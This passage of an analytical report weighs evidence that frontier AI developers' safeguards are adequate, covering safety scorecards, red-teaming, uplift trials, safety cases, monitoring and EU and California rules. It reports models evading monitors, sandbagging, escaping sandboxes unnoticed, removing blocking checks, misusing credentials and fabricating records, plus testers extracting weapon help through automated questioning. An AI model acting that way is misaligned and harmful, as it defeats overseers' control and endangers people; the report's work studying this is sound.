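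The companies scored lowest on defining their risk tolerance, the criterion most relevant to the dispute over adequacy. Every company scored below 25%. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For certain kinds of misuse, xAI uses a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept. Their figures therefore give a position on the horizontal axis of the frequency-number curves that regulators use for industrial accidents, but not on the vertical axis, which shows frequency.

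Other gaps make it hard to check a safeguard even when a company promises one. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its protections against misuse, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to get round them below 1%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, which some researchers consider the gravest risk. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet.

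These figures are based on earlier documents. Anthropic's 34% grades the commitments it made in 2025, under version 2.2 of its policy, which has since been replaced. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### The peer ceiling

Low scores might mean that the test is impossible to pass. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. They calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copies the best existing text on every criterion, to see how much of the shortfall the companies could avoid.

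Suppose two companies are graded on two equally important criteria. One scores 90% for board oversight and 0% for audits, and the other scores 0% for board oversight and 90% for audits. Each averages 45%, but the peer ceiling is 90%, because a third company could copy the high-scoring half of each framework. In the study, such a company would take its risk committee from G42, its advisory group from OpenAI and its dedicated risk officer from Anthropic.

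| Dimension | Median | Highest single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The overall ceiling of 54% is three times the median, so most companies could write a much better framework without inventing anything. The gap is largest in governance, where no single AI company scored above 49% but the best provisions of different companies would together earn 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and each AI company could copy what it lacks from the others, so the low scores are hard to blame on the state of the science.

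In risk analysis and evaluation, however, a company that copied everyone's best work would still score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may be failing to adopt known methods in governance, whereas in risk analysis the methods may not exist yet. This difference affects the choice between a moderate and a strict standard. A defender of a moderate standard can argue that companies shouldn't fail for lacking methods that nobody has developed, while a defender of a strict standard can reply that companies shouldn't take risks that nobody knows how to assess.

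One weakness of the ceiling is that it gives credit for what companies write. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A company may find it easy to promise a great deal if it builds less capable models and rarely has to keep the promise, or, more hopefully, the leaders may have something to learn. Another weakness is that practices that suit one company may not suit another.

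### Moving goalposts

Scorecards grade companies at one point in time, but a promise means less if the company is likely to withdraw it. In the Summer 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Reviewers called this pattern a "moving goalpost". Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently. Reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had backslid on the ones it had made.

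The reviewers worried most that each company's rules now depend on the others'. If every developer may relax its rules when a rival does, one careless company can loosen the rules across the industry. A marginal-risk test can have the same effect when competitors set the baseline. The companies have a serious reason for such clauses, since a careful developer that pauses alone might just let a less careful one take the lead. But the clauses make it hard to say in advance what would make any company stop.

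Stelling and colleagues found similar changes when they compared successive versions of two frameworks. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that could double the pace of AI progress from its 2020 to 2024 rate. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. The earlier version also named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while the later one referred to an "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

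xAI also supplies the most literal case of a moved goalpost. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them.

Not every change is a retreat in practice. A company may drop a threshold because it turned out to measure the wrong thing, or simplify a public document while making its internal rules stricter. Stelling and colleagues therefore consider whether a company explains its changes. They credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for removing its unilateral pause, and found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. An explanation helps outsiders judge whether a change was wise but does not restore the commitment.

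The grades don't reflect this retreat well. Anthropic's safety framework received a C in Summer 2025, a C+ in December and a B- in Summer 2026, the same edition in which a reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The new policy was more detailed and provided for outside reviews, which probably outweighed its weaker commitment to pause in the average. The B- is a reasonable guide to how thorough the document is, but the reviewer's comment is more informative about whether Anthropic would pause.

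### What the graders cannot see

Both scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true, though it also considers some evidence of conduct, such as benchmark results, lawsuits and the treatment of whistleblowers. But one reviewer said the domain on current harms did not fully represent them, and the institute advises treating benchmark results as a minimum.

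Security is the most serious gap in the scorecards. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their models' weights from theft, so the institute could not grade that protection. Stelling and colleagues did grade what companies wrote about security. Amazon came first with 74%, partly because it gave almost three pages of detail, including its encryption standards. xAI scored zero because it said only that it had appropriate standards. Amazon may well have the better security, but a longer description does not show that its weights are harder to steal.

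SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the study to frameworks because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. This made the comparison fairer, but it also made it reflect less of what companies actually do. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

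They also graded whether a process exists, not how good it is. Developer A would get credit for having a novice threshold even if it had set the threshold so high that no model could ever cross it, and for having an outside auditor even if the auditor knew nothing about biology. This limit is easy to miss. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), an article on an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, said a score of 100% meant that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI's own scale uses similar words, although its researchers saw only the written policies.

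### How much depends on the grader

Scorecards can rank the same two companies in opposite orders. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, which researcher Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also places Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework described its threat scenarios more explicitly and Google DeepMind's contained more discretionary wording. Both rankings can be right, because the other two scorecards also gave credit for things like safety research.

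Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a simpler rubric for frameworks in 2024, with seven criteria each graded from A to F, but did not apply it to any company. A short rubric is easier to use but leaves more to the grader's judgment. Stelling and colleagues published a reason, supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each of their 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see exactly where. The Future of Life Institute publishes reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's D+ for existential safety reflects agreement among reviewers or an average of Cs and Fs.

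Agreement between the scorecards is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Index borrows SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain and uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical research for existential safety. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, but they may well have missed anything that SaferAI overlooked.

Both organisations also have interests in the matter. SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The study's criteria come from a proposal for managing AI risk that three of its researchers helped write. Stelling and colleagues disclose the help to G42 and cite the proposal, and their published reasons let readers check for favouritism.

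The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict rules on AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several members of the institute's panel share its concerns about advanced AI. One of them is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that Russell wants companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control is no more than one in a hundred million. That is a hundred times stricter than the level at which Britain's workplace safety regulator considers the risk to one person insignificant. A panel that accepted a yearly risk of one in ten thousand might have graded existential safety more generously.

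The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute lists among its own projects, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company completed the institute's survey. These two indicators probably have little effect, since together they could change an overall score by at most 0.14 points if reviewers gave equal weight to the ten indicators on information sharing. Military use is more contentious. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* noted that the panel's view of companies' policies is not evidence that military use by itself makes a model unsafe.

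Some evidence counts against simple favouritism. Elon Musk supported the institute in its early years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), yet his company xAI got an F. The institute also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help them grade Chinese developers fairly, since those companies are governed more by regulation than by voluntary pledges. Reviewers still disagreed about how to grade several companies with few governance documents. Some found little to grade, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

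A strict panel can lower every company's grade without changing the companies' ranking, so these doubts mostly concern the letter grades. They matter less for specific findings that anyone can check, such as the lack of uplift trials or numerical targets for safeguards.

### How the companies replied

Mistral, which came last, made the most substantial objection. It told Axios that the Index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers decide how to use the models and can add whatever controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. According to an AFP report on NDTV, Mistral said the institute's method did not suit its way of developing AI.

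Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, and stopping them is nearly impossible once they have the weights. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy and test a model before release. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and they scored higher. Mistral promised a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, but never published one. Careful testing before release is more important for open models because, although a responsible customer can add controls, a malicious one can remove them.

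The other replies, all to the December 2025 edition, did not dispute particular grades. Google DeepMind told reporters that it would keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable. xAI sent The Philadelphia Inquirer the reply "Legacy media lies", apparently from an automated system. An OpenAI spokesperson told The American Bazaar that the company shares its frameworks, evaluations and research and continually strengthens its protections. That is broadly true, and the Index gives OpenAI a B- for information sharing, but the statement leaves open whether those protections are strong enough.

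Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He has an interest in saying so, and participation in 2026 was mixed. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, but xAI did not, for the first time since the Index began.

### What a C+ or 34% says about adequacy

Neither grade measures risk. A score of 34% doesn't mean a company is a third as safe as it should be, and doubling that score might not halve the danger. Stelling and colleagues say that companies could become substantially safer by copying the best frameworks, if better frameworks go with lower risk. That assumption is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not score an airline or a nuclear operator on the same criteria, so we can't tell from their study how far 34% is from normal practice in those industries.

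Low scores on particular criteria are more informative than high ones because they can show that the public case for a company's safety is incomplete. For example, a company that has never said what probability of catastrophe it accepts has not publicly shown that its risk is below that level, however good its private practice. A high score cannot show that a company is safe, since the company could have a perfect framework and ignore it.

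A moderate standard asks for tests, proportionate safeguards, disclosure and outside checks, so the separate findings are more helpful than the average for judging whether a company meets it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly test their models and disclose a good deal. They do worst on outside checks, since the Future of Life Institute found almost no truly independent review of their tests. On this evidence, they met part of a moderate standard in June 2026, and most of the other six companies met little of it.

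A strict standard requires a company to show that the absolute risk is very low, and neither scorecard records any company doing so. This conclusion does not depend on the weights or on how harshly the reviewers graded, because no company had stated a tolerable probability of harm to measure its risk against. The lack of such evidence does not mean that the risk is high.

The scorecards help least with the moderate standard's requirement for proportionate safeguards. Graders can record that a company has filters, monitoring and a plan to test them, but someone has to try attacking the safeguards to find out whether an attacker can get through.

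## What would show that safeguards work?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs people to try to get past AI models' safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express, describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, they sent it thousands of automated questions until it complied. AISI staff also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours, and by May 2026 they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested.

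The chatbot's refusal was evidence that a safeguard existed, and the automated questions tested whether it worked against someone determined. A company that describes its filters or counts its safety staff gives evidence only that safeguards exist. To show that they work, it has to report who attacked them, for how long and how often the attackers got through. Those results still need interpreting. A safeguard that takes an expert six hours to break may be too hard for any amateur, but it offers little protection if the expert then posts the method online.

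### How hard the testers tried

Safeguards have to contain whatever dangerous abilities a model has, so testers often switch them off and measure those abilities directly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one such test. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no planted way in, and asked models to take control of the research department's Windows systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

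The successes are strong evidence of ability, because no model could do this by luck every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and no test can show that they have finished it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no test team will draw out as much as internet users will after release, so developers should set their thresholds on the assumption that others will get further.

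Zero Energy was also easier than a real target in some ways. It had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which requires a different experiment.

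### Trials with novices

The invented Developer A's novice trial is an experiment of that kind, and its size matters a great deal. Suppose each group has 20 people, and two succeed with the search engine and five with the model. The model seems to make novices two and a half times as likely to succeed. But if the model made no difference, five or more of the seven successful people would still be in its group by chance about one time in five. With 200 people in each group, and 20 and 50 successes, 50 or more of the 70 successful people would be in the model's group by chance less than one time in 10,000.

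So far the trial measures only the danger. To test the safeguards, Developer A could add a third group that uses the model with its filters and account checks switched on. If this group does no better than the group with the search engine, Developer A has direct evidence that the safeguards work against novices. Developer A should also give the third group the best trick its own attackers have found for getting past the safeguards, since volunteers may not try as hard as someone who wants to cause an epidemic.

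Such trials are slow enough that a model can be outdated before they finish. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by early December Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. A four-month trial of GPT-6 Astra, even if started on its release date, would have ended after the model was outdated. A developer can partly solve this by running the trial on its strongest model and repeating it when cheaper tests show a large jump in ability.

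### What makes an outside test worth having

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a good result, but they still depend on the developer for access, and they need money. The British government has backed AISI with £360 million, while AISI's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Companies can also check each other. In an August 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, though only on models the other had already released.

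In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its work from inside. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the intended task. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that they will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that hard testing does not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

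The last claim is important because a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence if a model can plan subversion without revealing it.

The terms of publication also affect how much outsiders can learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may describe how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

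Outside testers can cause harm themselves. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. It tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned the tests before resuming most of them around 1 October, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Incident records

An incident record shows how models behaved when nobody had set them up to misbehave. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a developer with a million similar runs a year should expect about 21 cases. The rate may differ in other settings. Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments, which it can fix, but a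 later model with more access might do worse.

A record without failures is also limited evidence. By a common statistical rule, if a developer sees no failures in n independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n (at 95% confidence). To support a claim of less than one failure per million runs, Developer A would need about three million runs without a failure in realistic conditions, and would have to be confident that it would notice any failure.

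Companies that search harder for safety failures find more of them. OpenAI gave auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures, and the agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A developer that never ran such an audit would have fewer failures on record, but there would be less reason to trust that record.

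### Building a safety case

Someone has to combine these kinds of evidence into a judgment about risk, and a safety case is a way to do so openly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents it as a way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

A much simplified case for Developer A might go as follows.

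1. Claim: for the next six months, offering the model on Developer A's website will add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic.
2. Argument: with the same 100 attackers a year as in the earlier calculation, the yearly chance without AI is about 1 in 10,000. The unguarded model would multiply that chance by two and a half, adding 1.5 in 10,000, which is too much. The safeguards keep nine in ten attackers from getting useful help, so the model adds only 0.15 in 10,000.
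3. Evidence: the novice trial supports the figure of two and a half, attacks by an outside team support the nine in ten, and government threat assessments support the estimate of 100 attackers.
4. What would defeat it: a thief copies the model's weights, someone publishes a reliable way past the filters, the model deliberately underperformed in the trial, or many more people want to attack.

The fourth step helps critics identify which assumptions to challenge. On these figures, the claim would still hold if the safeguards stopped only a third of attackers. It would fail if there were 1,000 attackers, even with the safeguards on, so Developer A should worry more about its estimate of the number of attackers than about small flaws in its filters. It should also commit to a response, such as withdrawing the model if it cannot quickly fix a published way around the safeguards.

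### What OpenAI proposed in September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, applies this kind of argument at an earlier stage. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity nobody has seen before.

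OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier AI cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several executives, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for each training run, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also have to be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model.

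The automatic pause is the strongest of these rules because it does not depend on a manager deciding to stop. The vetoes are weaker than they look because everyone who holds one works for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz did not know whether the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if fully implemented. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned, arguing that reformers must look beyond specific rules to company culture. His point applies especially to safety cases, because staff who have already decided to go ahead can usually write an argument for doing so.

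### Tests that miss the point

On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published a paper on how safety tests mislead. Ryan quotes its central warning, that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. An eval is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour.

Anthropic criticized the use of refusal rates to measure safety, because a model that refuses every question about suicide scores perfectly while failing people who need help. It wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also criticized tests that consist of a single question. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as a way of helping a widowed relative find a partner, and each question looks innocent. Anthropic therefore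 simulates whole conversations and fails the model if it gives any inappropriate answer. Under this rule, a model that answers each message properly 99% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would fail about 18% of 20-message conversations.

Developers often use other AI models to grade the answers, and Anthropic warned that these graders can miss harmful information and give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own company. Small choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice, can also change the results. Most of these flaws have standard remedies, such as using new questions and comparing the grades with those of human graders, but it is harder to fix a test that the model recognises as a test.

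### Models that recognise tests

In an OpenAI study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work, taken from anonymised records. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the feared pattern, in which a model behaves well when it detects a test and badly otherwise.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. Depending on the model, they mentioned being under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warnings for a trick. The study shows that a test can mislead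 in either direction when the model recognises it, but it covered only six models and matched tests to real work only roughly, so it doesn't show that tests usually make models look worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly combines fixed tests with monitoring of actual use and adversarial audits.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be more dangerous. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and could hide a capability in order to be released or avoid monitoring. The company now builds some tests from real internal records to make them more realistic.

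For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI model check a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without mentioning it in its reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that this assumption could fail just when the danger became serious. Finding no sandbagging in the 1,000 transcripts would suggest that visible sandbagging affects fewer than about 0.3% of runs, but it would not be evidence about sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text.

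### Why models are getting harder to monitor

Developers look for hidden intentions mostly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that this method had become less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests undetected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text and stressed that the evasion occurred largely when testers asked for it.

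That qualification is fair, but *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay, quotes OpenAI's finding that its standard tests also showed a decrease. The essay predicts that within a year this safeguard will probably no longer work. Fortune (2026) reported a related worry about Astra's design, which repeats some of its internal processing instead of writing out every step. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about what competitors might do with the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

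AISI has since found similar trends at other companies. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in December that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes their experiments in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

In one test, models solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has nothing to check in such cases. In another test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

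AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Monitoring therefore works best where misbehaviour is complicated or hard to hide, but AISI saw no sign that the rise in undetected escapes would reverse by itself.

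### Detection and prevention

One reviewer for the AI Safety Index objected that detecting a problem does not prevent it. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, later also warned that detection after an incident would not be enough. His warning followed tests in 2026 in which models took unauthorised actions.

Developers don't usually claim that monitoring is enough on its own. OpenAI calls alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developer intends) its main protection against misbehaviour, and monitoring an additional layer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes "defense in depth", in which other safeguards limit the harm if one fails. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. It also keeps frontier training off the live internet and has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.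 Some monitors prevent harm by blocking an action before the model can complete it.

Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten, and their failures are independent, all three miss only one in 1,000. But if in one case in 100 the model understands the whole arrangement well enough to get past all three, they fail together at least that often, however well each did in separate tests.

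In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Better alignment would explain the drop, but reasoning that reveals less could explain part of it, and OpenAI reported both changes at once. The critics are right that a low number of flags from a monitor can't establish safety on its own. OpenAI still has a good case for keeping the monitor, as long as it doesn't treat a low number of flags as proof of alignment.

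### What a moderate and a strict judge would accept

A moderate judge would want Developer A to publish a large enough trial with its safeguards on, let independent attackers report how they got past them, and show that its monitors catch most staged misbehaviour in realistic conditions. A safety case would have to cover what happens when the evidence changes. The results would not need to be perfect. If Developer A's model escaped from a weak sandbox as often as Mythos 5.2 did, the judge could ask for a stronger sandbox and another test instead of a halt. Tests that change a decision would count in a company's favour, as when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception.

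A strict judge could accept evidence that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards, if outsiders had tried hard to draw out dangerous abilities. That argument gets harder to make as models improve, and it already fails for the two Astra models on the kind of intrusion AISI tested. Otherwise, Developer A would have to show that its safeguards hold even if the model is working against them, and that the remaining risk is below a stated limit with room for error. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's directors warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that researchers have no reliable evidence that existing safeguards will control more powerful systems.

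Testing alone can't provide such evidence at the strictest limits. To show through testing that a system meets Stuart Russell's limit of a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of failure a year, a developer would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure, by the rule for clean records. The developer would therefore have to explain why the system cannot escape control, and experts would have to try to refute that explanation and fail.

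## What do laws and official codes treat as enough?

The European Union and California both have rules for frontier AI in force, and both expect a developer to have a safety framework and follow it. Neither sets a limit on the risk of catastrophe, though a strict judge would want developers to prove that the risk is below one. The rules differ mainly in whether anyone can tell a developer that its framework is too weak.

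### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms the models could cause. These duties currently apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. In July 2025 that included every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

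The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how a company can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Act also binds companies that don't sign. The EU's AI Office assesses whether companies that rely on the Code comply.

The central part of the Code is a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

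1. The developer divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do. At least one tier has to be beyond the current model's reach.
2. It explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify why this method works.
3. It adds a safety margin, which must also allow for the model improving after the tests.
4. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. This applies to developing and using the model as well as to releasing it.
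5. It gives the AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The result is much like a safety case, but the Code does not set how low the risk must be. A developer may estimate the risk in words, such as "unlikely". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that companies choose their own risk tolerance but must do so in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release. This protection is incomplete because a company may still rewrite its framework between releases, though it must record how and why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

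The Code leaves companies to set their own risk thresholds. Markus Anderljung, one of the six vice-chairs who helped draft its safety chapter, had earlier argued together with Koessler and Schuett that regulators should ideally set them.

The main pressure on a lenient company is its duty to keep its framework and tests at the state of the art. But the Code defines best practice as whatever developers of such models accept as best at the time. As with ALARP, weak filters could therefore pass if every leading developer had them.

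The Code also exempts a model from the security requirements if someone has already released a more capable one for download. The exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But it means one company's careless release can exempt its competitors' less capable models.

### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a broader safety bill that critics found heavy-handed, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure instead.

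The law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. They must write, publish and follow a framework describing their approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of model weights. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

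SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Unlike the British benchmark for accidents that kill 50 or more people, this definition includes no frequency, so a court would have to decide how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "material".

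Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, the definition of an incident is narrow, and most of it covers only cases where someone was killed or hurt, or where the harm reached the catastrophic level. If a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company without injuring anyone, its developer may not have to report the break-in unless the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the EU's Code, a developer must report any serious cybersecurity breach involving its model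 within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

### A weak policy, faithfully followed

Suppose the fictional Developer A weakens its framework by raising the novice threshold from twice the success rate of novices with a search engine to ten times that rate. Below the threshold, it relies on the model's own refusals, without filters, account checks or outside testers. Its latest model makes novices two and a half times as likely to succeed, so the company releases it with no further safeguards, as the framework provides.

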